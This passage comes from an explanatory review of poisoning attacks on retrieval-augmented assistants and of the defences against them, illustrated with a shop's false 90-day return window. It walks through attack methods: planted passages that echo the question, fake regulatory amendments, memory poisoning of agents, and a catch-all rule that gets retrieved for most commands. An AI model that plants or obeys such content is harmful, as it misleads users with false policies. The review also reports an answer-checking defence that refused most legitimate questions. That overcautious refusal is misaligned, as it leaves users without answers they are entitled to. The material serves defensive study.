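Korn made sure that correct information was available but did not vary the amount. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their benchmark covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks try to produce a chosen false answer, and the other six try to make the system refuse to answer. They ran the attacks on five standard question collections, then on enlarged versions with extra texts that contain the correct answers.

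The seven false-answer attacks succeeded on 51% to 97% of questions in the standard version of Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG reached 62%, far below its original 97%. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to using a different model. All the attacks did much worse on the enlarged versions. The table gives the results for PoisonedRAG and for the CorruptRAG variant that Korn also used.

| Natural Questions version | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
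|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 88% |
| Medium enlargement | 11% | 50% |
| Large enlargement | 3% | 20% |

For most questions in the standard version, only one of the five passages the model received was correct. The enlarged versions supplied more correct passages, which gave the model better evidence against the false claim. The effect is more striking because the benchmark's retrieval scores imply five planted texts per question, even for CorruptRAG. However, its strength varied, and CorruptRAG still succeeded 44% of the time on the large version of MS-MARCO.

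A shop with a single returns page is much closer to the standard version.

### Differences between models

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested ten language models and found all of them vulnerable, although Claude resisted markedly better than the others. More recently, *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared models and reported attack success rates from 46.7% to 93.3%.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, out of 15 | Success rate |
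|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 | 14 | 93.3% |

With 15 scenarios per model, a single scenario changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.3 runs from about 25% to 70%, so the order of the first four models means very little, though Llama 4 does stand out.

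The test also measured whether the model would pass on usable instructions for an attack, such as a way around a login check, rather than whether it would repeat false facts. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but that training doesn't help against a false return window, because "90 days" doesn't look dangerous. Thornton also skipped the retriever by putting two planted documents that worked together directly into the prompt, alongside five harmless ones. In a separate test on a collection of computer security questions, with ordinary vector search, both documents of a pair reached the top five results in only 19 of 50 attempts.

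### What counts as a success

These figures vary partly because of how responses were scored. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. This rule gave a 97% success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, compared with 92% when they read the responses themselves. The rule also counts responses that mention the false answer in order to reject it. In Korn's test of plain retrieval, about 92% of responses contained the attacker's answer, but the rate fell to 83% once Korn excluded those that went on to give the correct one.

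In Thornton's tests, two measures of the same responses gave very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on attack instructions in 60% of scenarios, but an AI judge found safety violations in only 6.7%, whereas GPT-4o passed on instructions in 53.3% and was judged to have violated safety in 86.7%. Attack success rates are of little use for ranking products unless the same people tested every product in the same way.

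### Getting the false content in

In the experiments on false answers, the researchers put the planted text into the knowledge base themselves, so the success rates don't measure how often an attacker would manage to insert it. Zou and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker could do so by citing an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That argument is reasonable for a system that retrieves from Wikipedia, but the public can't edit a shop's internal wiki.

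Research on agent memory has begun to test this step, because an agent decides for itself what to save. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier memory attacks for giving the attacker direct access to the memory or to the agent. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) let the attacker control only outside material that the agent reads as it works, such as web pages and emails. Their attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, succeeded about half the time. The agent that read and wrote its memory more freely was easier to attack.

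An attack counts as successful here if the agent stored the attacker's content, whether or not it later repeated that content to a customer. The average also covers six kinds of attack, most of which plant commands, false records of past tasks or faulty procedures. Only one kind consists of invented facts without any instruction, such as a customer's claim that the return window is 90 days. The average is therefore only a rough guide to how often an agent would save such a claim.

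Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted instructions in 155 sequences of tasks and followed them through five memory systems. All five systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. The researchers also tracked how planted content spreads when an agent retrieves a stored entry, acts on it and then saves a new note that repeats it. If a false 90-day return window spread in the same way, deleting the customer's original claim would not remove the notes in which the assistant had repeated it.

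## Experiments on policy and regulation documents

Most of the attacks described so far targeted public facts, which a model may have learned in training. Two studies attacked collections of rules instead. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), is about an assistant that answers questions on UK building regulations. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) is about 60 rules for simulated military robots.

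Building regulations are much like a shop's policies. Many specify a number, such as the minimum width of a staircase, and the right number is whatever the current official document gives. Officials also amend them from time to time, so a new document that contradicts an old one may be genuine.

### The building-regulations assistant

The assistant's knowledge base held two long volumes: a merged edition of the government's guidance on meeting the regulations and a general manual. LightRAG, an open-source system, split them into 850 passages and built a knowledge graph, which links related items in the documents. To build the graph, a language model extracted items such as "escape stair" from every passage and wrote short descriptions of them and of how they relate. For each question, LightRAG gave the answering model, a version of DeepSeek, up to 20 passages and matching descriptions from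 the graph.

Yingyan He wrote 150 questions, 120 of them with numerical answers. One asks for the minimum widths of three kinds of escape stair, which are 1,000, 1,100 and 800 mm. With nothing planted in the knowledge base, about 90% of the answers contained every required value.

The thesis's main experiment was pre-registered, with its hypotheses, statistical tests and success thresholds recorded before the first attack. This makes it hard to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. A second batch of experiments in November also had written plans, but was not part of the original registration.

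The scoring rule is much stricter than in most poisoning studies. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal. The assistant answered each question three times, and a question counted as flipped if at least two answers met all three conditions.

### What the attacks achieved

The main attack followed the PoisonedRAG method. Each planted passage repeated the target question and added a paragraph in the style of the regulations that gave a false value. With five passages per question, the attack flipped the answers to 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. It succeeded all three times on 19 of those and never on 93 other questions.

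| Planted passages per question | Answers with the attacker's value and no correct one | Answers with no correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 16% | 48% |
| 5 | 24% | 61% |

The assistant already cited the planted passage in every answer when there was only one, so adding more did not improve retrieval. With the extra passages, the planted share of the cited references rose from about 22% to 42%, even though the assistant also cited more genuine passages than before.

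The model was no more resistant to false values that made buildings less safe by loosening a rule than to ones that tightened it. The thesis tested one value of each kind on 127 questions, and each kind flipped the answers to 23 of them. Accuracy on untargeted questions fell by four percentage points, which could be chance.

Another attack used the knowledge graph. It took something that appears in two parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and planted false claims about where a rule applies. It flipped the answers to 22 of the 150 questions and, contrary to the registered prediction, did not beat the text attack. The graph attack could not be built for seven questions, which were counted as failures. The text attack also worked without the graph, lowering accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71% in a follow-up test that used only ordinary vector search.

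The most worrying results came from invented amendments. Yingyan He wrote three fake notices from 2026, each changing one value, and collected 18 answers across two versions of the knowledge base. All 18 repeated the fake value and stated that the amendment had replaced the original rule. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, attributed it to the 2019 edition, and said that a 2026 booklet had raised it to 900 mm. Under the strict rule, none of these attacks counted as successful because the correct number was still there, and ten of the answers were marked correct. A builder reading them would use the false number. A wider staircase would do little harm, but another notice lowered the height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 mm. Three notices are too few to estimate a success rate.

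### Why 22% here and about 90% elsewhere

The 22% seems inconsistent with PoisonedRAG's success rate of about 90%, which was also measured with five planted texts per question. Much of the difference may come from the scoring. The fake amendments succeeded 18 times out of 18 under Zou and colleagues' looser rule, which counts any response containing the false answer, but never under the strict rule.

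The strict rule is especially demanding for questions with several parts. If an attacker changes only the 800 mm in the staircase question, an answer that still gives the other two widths correctly can't count as a successful attack. In 61% of answers, no value was correct. This share is another reasonable measure of the damage, and it is much closer to the older figure.

The prompts also differed. In PoisonedRAG, planted texts filled almost all of the five places for retrieved passages, whereas the building assistant's prompt had room for 20 and usually included plenty of genuine ones. The models, questions and documents differed too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much of the gap each explains is unknown.

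Neither number is a forecast for a shop. The rate could be higher than 22% because a false page can completely replace a single value, such as a return window. It could also be lower because few shops will have five false pages written to match one question. The thesis covers one system, one commercial model and one country's regulations, in English. Its author also wrote the questions, and may have favoured clearly worded rules. The attacks that produced both numbers ran only on the two-volume knowledge base, so their success in a larger and messier collection is unknown.

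### One planted rule among sixty

Solanki and colleagues tested a much smaller knowledge base of 60 rules for how drones, ground vehicles and a robot should guard a set of gates. For each operator command, the retriever passes the three closest rules to a language model, which assigns the machines.

The attackers did not know the commands in advance. They wrote a rule that mentioned drones, vehicles, robots, gates, checkpoints and security, and that sent everything to the north gate. This one rule reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands because it shared words with almost any command. With five planted rules, an average of 2.65 of the three rules given to the model were false.

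The figure of 17 out of 20, or 85%, is how often a planted rule reached the model. The researchers treated every such case as a failed mission, but did not report how often the machines went to the wrong gate. In terms of the earlier formula, they measured P(retrieved) and left out P(adopted | retrieved). These can differ widely. In the building-regulations results, a single planted passage reached the model every time but replaced the correct value in only 13% of answers.

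The retrieval result still matters for a shop with a few dozen pages, because an old catch-all page about returns, refunds, gifts and deliveries might also come up for many questions, even without an attacker.

Solanki and colleagues also built a detector that caught all 24 of their planted rules without blocking a genuine one. It relies partly on the planted rules being about equally close to all three categories in the knowledge base, which would not be true of a false page about returns alone. They also set one of the detector's cut-offs after seeing the gap between these same genuine and planted rules, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems.

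### Confidence when the answer is wrong

False answers would be easier to catch if they sounded doubtful. Yingyan He checked whether they did by analysing the wording of answers and by asking the model how sure it was.

An answer counted as strongly assertive if it stated a requirement with a word such as "must" or "shall" and neither hedged nor mentioned a conflict between sources. Poisoning lowered the share of fully correct answers by 21.6 percentage points, from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points, to 58.6%, which could be due to chance. These figures cover all 150 questions, about half of which the attacker had targeted.

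Completely wrong answers did not sound less certain than correct ones. Twelve of the 16 (75%) were strongly assertive, compared with 56% of the correct answers, though 16 is too few to conclude that errors sound more certain. In a small sign of caution, 9.4% of the correct answers mentioned that sources disagreed when the knowledge base contained planted text, whereas none had done so before.

The tone probably stayed steady because the planted passages were written in the style of the regulations. The assistant was instructed to answer from the supplied text, and it reproduced the style along with the content.

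#### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

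ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Suppose a shop's assistant answers 100 questions and reports 100% confidence in 80 answers and 75% in the other 20. Someone then plants false pages in its knowledge base, and the assistant's reported confidence stays the same.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct before poisoning | Correct after poisoning |
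|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 72 (90%) | 48 (60%) |
| 75% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) |

The error rises from 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08 before poisoning to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.38 afterwards. The assistant is no less confident, but its confidence is a much less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct.

Planted text also made the building-regulations assistant's confidence ratings less reliable in the November tests. The model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, treated in the analysis as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Calibration error rose from 0.104 without planted text to 0.309 with it. The share of answers given the top rating fell from 95% to 75%, but only 61.6% of those top-rated answers were correct, down from 91.4%. On the targeted questions alone, 11.9% of the top-rated answers were correct.

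Treating a 5 as complete certainty is debatable, and treating it as less than certain would give different error values. A further test used only the order of the ratings. It measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.650 without poisoning and 0.489 with it, so its ratings no longer helped to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and a gentler conversion would not change this.

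#### Other evidence on confidence

The thesis cites a study that found the same problem on general questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, prompted small open models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. When a Llama model received only a correct passage, its calibration error averaged 0.093. Adding two passages that supported wrong answers raised the error to between 0.445 and 0.525, depending on the position of the correct passage. A DeepSeek model did about as badly. Average confidence hardly changed for either model. In one example, the three passages named three different planets. The model's response mentioned this but gave a wrong planet with 80% confidence.

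The Llama model did even worse when it received only false passages, with an average error of 0.777. This resembles a customer's question that retrieves only the false 90-day page. Liu and colleagues trained the models on about 2,000 examples to detect contradictions and treat conflicting passages as unreliable. This cut the error by roughly a tenth on their scale, but when a model retrieves only a false page, there is no contradiction to detect.

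In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) rated the tone of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). Wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher when the models were given false passages than when they were given Wikipedia passages. The comparison used 100 questions, two older models and the researcher's own ratings. Some of the Wikipedia passages may also have lacked the answer, which would explain the hedging.

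The other experiment, in *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested four models built to make fast decisions and report their confidence. The researchers gave them 1,440 artificial web pages, each with some figures and a task. Calibration error averaged 0.026 on the clean pages and rose above 0.36 when a comment on the page contained a false claim about the figures or the result. The models made many of the wrong decisions with high confidence, so sending only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed these errors.

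On 48 of those tasks, a model that wrote a very short chain of reasoning handled 96% of the poisoned pages correctly, compared with 39% for a fast version built on the same underlying model. But the true figures were on the page, so simple arithmetic could expose the false claim, which isn't possible for a policy such as a shop's 30-day return window.

### Three layers of defence

Yingyan He also tested three defences, alone and in every combination.

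- **The provenance filter** uses a list of approved documents. Provenance means a verifiable record of where a document came from, who approved it and which version it is. The list holds a digital fingerprint of each document, and the filter pushes passages from unlisted documents so far down the ranking that they miss the prompt.
- **The graph check** compares numbers in the knowledge graph with a table of verified values and removes relations that contradict it.
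- **The answer check** uses a separate model to judge whether each sentence of an answer follows from the sources it cites. If the model can't confirm a sentence, the assistant withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

The tests used the graph attack, with 72 targeted questions and 78 others. In the table, a refusal counts as a failure to answer correctly.

| Defences switched on | Attack success | Refusals, targeted questions | Correct, targeted questions | Correct, other questions |
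|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance + graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Provenance + answer | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph + answer | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

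The full defence stopped every attack, largely by refusing to answer. Every combination of defences that included the answer check refused between 69% and 80% of the targeted questions, and the answer check alone cut accuracy on the other questions by 74 points. The answer check never identified a contradiction, and withheld answers only because it could not confirm a sentence.

Part of the trouble was that LightRAG cites whole files instead of individual passages, so the checker had to compare each sentence with a lot of unrelated text. A better version might refuse far less, but it would still face the problem that an answer copied faithfully from a planted passage does follow from its source. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used evaluation tools have the same weakness, because they measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text and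 not whether that text is sound. In the building-regulations tests without the provenance filter, the checking model was on average more confident about wrong answers that cited planted passages than about correct answers.

The provenance filter did far better, doubling the share of correct answers to targeted questions. It excluded the planted documents because they were not on its list, without judging their content. A separate test with nothing planted found no loss of accuracy in the main configuration, but the data could not rule out a loss of up to 4.64 points, just under the registered limit of five. A variant that searched for suspicious passages by a different route through the graph lost 32 points.

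The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and most of the attack's false claims were about where rules apply, which can't be checked against a table of numbers.

Adding defences could also make results worse. With the provenance filter alone, the system answered 85.6% of targeted questions correctly. Adding the answer check reduced this to 19.4%, because the checker withheld answers that the filter had already made safe. Attacks designed to evade the defences did no better than the ordinary one, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the filter removed every planted passage regardless of its wording. Nobody has tested these defences against the text attack, which was the more successful of the two.

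### Real amendments and fake ones

A filter that trusts only listed documents would presumably also block a genuine amendment that nobody has listed yet. Yingyan He tested this with a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it.

| Status of the amendment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not in the knowledge base | 3 of 20 |
| In the knowledge base but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
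| In the knowledge base and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

Blocking the amendment apparently did no harm, but only because its contents still reached the prompt. When LightRAG indexed the document, the language model wrote its contents into the descriptions in the knowledge graph. These descriptions merge information from several documents and don't record which document each part came from. The filter removed the amendment's passages from the prompt but left the descriptions in. In the thesis's check of the prompts for 16 of the questions, the amendment's distinctive wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 and never among the passages.

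Planted text can also reach the assistant through the graph descriptions. With the provenance filter on, the assistant cited no planted passage in the few attacks that still succeeded. For two of the questions in those attacks, the graph descriptions in the prompts contained the false claim every time. An organisation with this kind of system therefore has to check documents before the software indexes them, because filtering passages when a customer asks a question is too late.

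Ordinary vector search has no such descriptions, so the filter would probably work as intended there. It would block both fake amendments and genuine ones missing from the list, so customers would hear the old rule until somebody updated it.

It is hard to tell from an amendment's text whether it is real, because a competent fake, like a genuine notice, names the old rule, announces the new one and cites an authority. Lu and colleagues built their attack on this form. Yingyan He cites work on a related graph attack in which the most influential part of the false story was its claim to be more recent. But an assistant that distrusted every claim to be more recent would be useless for rules that do change.

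Assistants can also mishandle genuine amendments. The thesis reports a test with no attacker, in which real amended editions were added to two larger versions of the knowledge base and the assistant was asked about rules that would take effect 18 days later. On each version, one of five answers presented a future rule as already in force. Two of those five answers were also checked for attribution, and neither credited the rule to the right document. The numbers are tiny, but they show that an assistant can make a false policy statement from a document that is genuine and correct.

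The thesis recommends that organisations add new documents only through a secure, logged process, and that answers cite the document they rely on, with its edition and start date. A person should check the official source whenever an answer reports an amendment. At the shop, a page changing the return window to 90 days would stay out of the index until the manager responsible for returns had approved it.

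Approval shows where a page came from, but not whether it is still correct. The expired Christmas promotion would be on the list with a valid fingerprint, so the list would also need an end date for each document.

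## Tests of defences and what they cost

A shop can stop a false returns page at four points: before the software indexes it, when the retriever picks passages, when the model reads them, and just before the answer reaches the customer. A check before indexing runs once per document, while most later checks run for every question.

### Admission control

Under admission control, a document enters the index only after it passes fixed checks. Each page needs a source the software can verify, a named owner, a version number, start and expiry dates, and approval from someone who knows the rule. At the shop, the returns manager would own the returns page, and the Christmas promotion page would have expired automatically in January.

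Patil (2026) designed RAGShield for US government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. It borrows from software security, where developers sign their programs so that users can detect tampering. RAGShield first strips hidden text from a document and computes a fingerprint of the rest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. The source signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the index rejects documents whose signature is missing or wrong.

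Each source also has a trust score, from 1.0 for laws and regulations down to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. The retriever uses it to adjust the ranking:

adjusted score = similarity × trust^α

The setting α controls how much a source's trust score affects a page's score. Suppose the shop's false page, with a similarity of 0.97, came from a supplier with a trust score of 0.3. At α = 1, the false page's score drops to 0.29, while the true page's score stays at 0.96.

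Signatures don't stop an employee with a valid key from adding a false page, so RAGShield also compares each new document with the existing ones. It flags a document if it covers the same topic as an authoritative one but doesn't match it, if few other documents support it, or if it lies far from the others on its topic.

Patil tested the scheme on 500 Wikipedia passages, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions.

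| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider, forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

When an insider changed single numbers in 20 existing pages, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded against the full system. The comparison step checks only new documents, so it skipped the edited pages. An employee who mistypes 30 as 90 on the shop's real returns page would cause the same problem. Patil proposes storing a fingerprint of each page at approval, checking it regularly and requiring new approval for every edit.

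The comparison step also depends on the existing documents being accurate. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of those documents were already false, and 12.9% of the time when 10% were. A shop should therefore review its old pages before installing such a system.

Patil also gives a formula for attacks by outsiders who can't forge signatures. If a share p of the documents have valid signatures, the attack success rate should be at most (1 − p) times the undefended rate, or a tenth of it when 90% are signed. The proof doesn't justify this bound, because an attacker who can still add unsigned pages may need only one. It safely supports only the special case in which the index rejects all unsigned documents, so these outsiders can't add any.

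These results support the design more than they show how well it would perform. Patil simulated the signatures and did not run the questions through a deployed language model. The undefended attacks also succeeded far less often than in most other experiments, so the defence had less to prevent. Patil reports no false alarms but describes no test with genuine policy changes, which, like poisoned pages, cover the same topic as an authoritative page but differ from it. If the shop cut its return window to 21 days, the new page could well set off the alarm, and a person would have to approve it.

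The signatures add little computing time, about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question. The larger burden is organisational, since most government documents don't have them yet. As a stopgap, Patil suggests verifying the web address a document came from or recording its fingerprint when it enters the index. A plain list of approved documents can also work well. The one Yingyan He tested on building regulations caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

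### Stale and duplicate pages

Signatures do not protect against a genuine page that is out of date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 to 60 days. An ordinary retriever scores both versions almost the same.

Technical manuals have the same problem. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a question about one version of the programming tool Node.js for which the retriever returned passages from three versions. The passages gave conflicting information about whether a function was experimental, stable or due for removal. The VersionRAG system records how versions relate to one another and searches within the right one. It correctly answered 90% of questions about versioned documents, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

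In the experiments of *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents led models to give wrong answers to questions they otherwise got right, and adding dates changed little. But large models responded almost perfectly if the text explicitly stated when the evidence stopped applying. The paper recommends recording when each document is valid and which document replaces it.

The shop has to put the statement in every passage, because the software may split a page just below the heading that contains the dates. The statement also has to describe the rule precisely. Suppose the Christmas promotion gave anyone who bought in December 90 days to return their purchase. A customer who bought a coat on 20 December can still return it in February, but an assistant that no longer had the promotion page would wrongly refuse her. The wording "90 days for purchases made from 1 to 31 December" gives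 the model enough information to answer both her and the customer who bought a jacket in January. The shop can delete the page once the 90 days have passed for the last December purchase.

Duplicate pages are simpler to fix. The shop should keep one official page per rule and replace the copies with links, so that a policy change needs only one edit.

*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' AI agents, describes how an assistant should respond when an old page gets through anyway. In its scenario, a manager asks about an employee's leave. The search returns an outdated policy, the assistant's memory contains an exception once made for someone else, and the employee's location has a stricter rule. The assistant should disregard the outdated page and the old exception, answer from the approved policy, pass any request for an exception to a person, and record its reasons. Systems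 can be tested against this standard. The hardest part for most would be identifying the approved page, which requires records made when pages are admitted.

### Filtering what the retriever finds

A filter between the retriever and the model can remove suspicious passages that are already in the index. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) built one with three parts.

- **Clustering** converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a second encoder, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest group.
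- **The structural filter** removes passages whose opening words closely repeat the question, a typical feature of PoisonedRAG texts.
- **The consistency check** asks a language model to answer from memory, then removes passages that strongly contradict its answer without evidence of a real update.

By default, TRIS uses the first two filters and adds the third only when they disagree. The researchers planted five texts per question and retrieved 50 passages. The table shows the results of the first two filters.

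| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, TRIS | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack, no filter | Correct under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the system with the filter on was still 16 points less accurate under attack than it had been without an attack. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this gap to the filter removing genuine evidence. The comparison doesn't include a run with the filter on and no planted text, so it doesn't show how much accuracy customers would lose when there is no attack.

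The structural filter accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. Alone, it cut this attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. But it would have no basis for removing an expired promotion, which doesn't begin by repeating a customer's question.

Running all three filters on every question raised attack success from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA, because the consistency check discarded accurate passages that didn't match the model's predictions. The check was more useful against attackers who knew how the defence worked. It lowered their success on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

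A consistency check that relies on the model's memory can't recognise a false return window at a shop the model has never heard of. Bin Munir and colleagues tested ten questions about events after the model's training. The check let every passage through, so it did no harm, and the other two filters removed all 30 planted texts. Clustering needs many passages to work well. When the retriever supplied only five, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

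### Answering from each passage separately

Filters like TRIS come with no guarantee, but *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that has one. The method, RobustRAG, gives the model one passage at a time and collects a separate answer for each, so a false passage can corrupt only its own answer. It then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one of them.

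The simplest way to combine the retrieved passages is a vote. Suppose a large retailer's assistant retrieves seven passages about returns. Six give the true window of 30 days, and one, an old leaflet, gives 90. An attacker then plants passages with the 90-day figure, and each replaces a true one in the seven retrieved.

| Planted passages | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
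| 0 | 6 | 1 | 30 days |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 30 days |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 30 days |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 90 days |

In general, nothing the attacker writes can change the result if the leading answer beats the runner-up by more than the number of planted passages, counting only the genuine passages that are sure to remain. With two planted passages, the five genuine ones split four to one, and the lead of three is enough to keep the answer safe. With three planted passages, the remaining four split three to one, and the lead of two is too small.

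Voting works when the possible answers are fixed in advance, but in free text, "30 days" and "you have thirty days from purchase" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. A second version instead combines the predicted probabilities for each next word.

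Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions a system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. With one bad passage among ten, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer questions. These are worst-case figures. On one set of short-answer questions, a system with a certified accuracy of 38% answered 72% correctly during an actual poisoning attack, compared with 16% for ordinary RAG. With no attack, it answered 71% correctly and ordinary RAG answered 69%. Longer answers suffered more. With the keyword method, the quality score for short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8.

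Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long in these tests. The number of model calls grows with the number of passages. Bin Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 calls per question when they ran RobustRAG in their own setup.

The guarantee requires more useful true passages than false ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that without this majority, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. The small shop has one true returns page and one false page, so the vote is a tie. Deleting duplicate pages makes this worse because it also removes votes. Keeping the copies would be a poor solution, though, since five copies of a page provide no more evidence than one, and all five may be out of date.

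#### Later versions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also obtains a separate answer from each document, but doesn't reduce the answers to keywords. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model writes its reply from the full text of those documents. If two sets are equally large, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked documents.

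This defence reduced ordinary accuracy less than RobustRAG did. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions and no attack, accuracy was 66.0% with this defence, 60.4% with RobustRAG and 66.6% with no defence. With one malicious document at the top of the list, accuracy was 59.6% with this defence, 57.6% with RobustRAG and 31.2% with no defence. That attack used planted instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts. Their main guarantee is that the probability of keeping only genuine documents approaches 100% as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are malicious and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors.

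The tie-breaking rule makes sense for web search, where a high rank partly reflects a site's reputation. In the shop's knowledge base, rank reflects only how closely the wording matches the question. The false page scores 0.97 and the true one 0.96, so the rule would keep the false page.

More recent work tries to reduce computation or improve filtering. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far planted texts can shift the meaning of the retrieved set, partly to avoid RobustRAG's many model calls. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for documents that produce unusual internal activations in a separate model. Its guarantee holds only if most of the retrieved documents are not poisoned.

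### Checking the answer against its source

The last check compares the finished answer with the passages it cites. It can catch a hallucination, such as an answer of "45 days" that cites a page listing 30, but it can't catch an answer of 90 days drawn from a false page that lists 90, because the answer matches its source.

*Trustworthy RAG* tested defences on 100 samples, 15 of them with poisoned documents. Comparing the answer with its sources caught none of the 15. Adding checks for suspicious wording and for disagreement between documents caught six, with no false alarms. In separate tests by type of attack, the full system caught all 15 cases of planted instructions but none of the 15 in which someone had swapped a name or number, which is the type of attack that would change a return window.

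The full system's 91% accuracy on the mixed test sounds much better than six out of 15 because 85 of the 100 samples were clean. A program that approved everything would have scored 85%. The checks also added almost 15 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

*FVA-RAG* (2025) treats the first answer as a draft and searches for evidence against it. At the shop, this could find a true page that was almost included in the prompt. The shop could also compare the answer with a separate record, such as the return window set in the refund software. That works only if the record doesn't take its number from the page the answer relied on.

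### Saying that no policy turned up

When a customer asks about returning a gift without a receipt and the shop has no rule on gifts, the assistant should say that it found no rule. It shouldn't claim that the shop has none, since the search may have missed one. It can then offer to pass the question to the staff.

A retriever always returns its closest passages, so the system needs a way to recognise when none of them answers the question. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both prompt the model to reply "I don't know" when a passage has no relevant information, and leave those replies out of the count. If no replies remain, a policy assistant could report that it found no policy.

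*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that search company documents. Some questions have no answer in the documents, and an assistant passes only if it says the answer is missing. Others involve a document and its nearly identical replacement, and an assistant fails if it reports only the outdated information. An operator can write both kinds of question about its own rules in an afternoon.

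Refusing to answer can prevent attacks, but it also makes a system less useful. In Yingyan He's building-regulations tests, every setup that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the targeted questions, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 points.

### Why attack success rate misleads

Suppose two assistants each answer the same 100 questions twice, once with a false page planted for each question and once with nothing planted.

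| Result per 100 questions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| **False pages planted** | | |
| Attacker's answer | 5 | 5 |
| Correct | 80 | 20 |
| Refused | 10 | 72 |
| Other wrong answer | 5 | 3 |
| **Nothing planted** | | |
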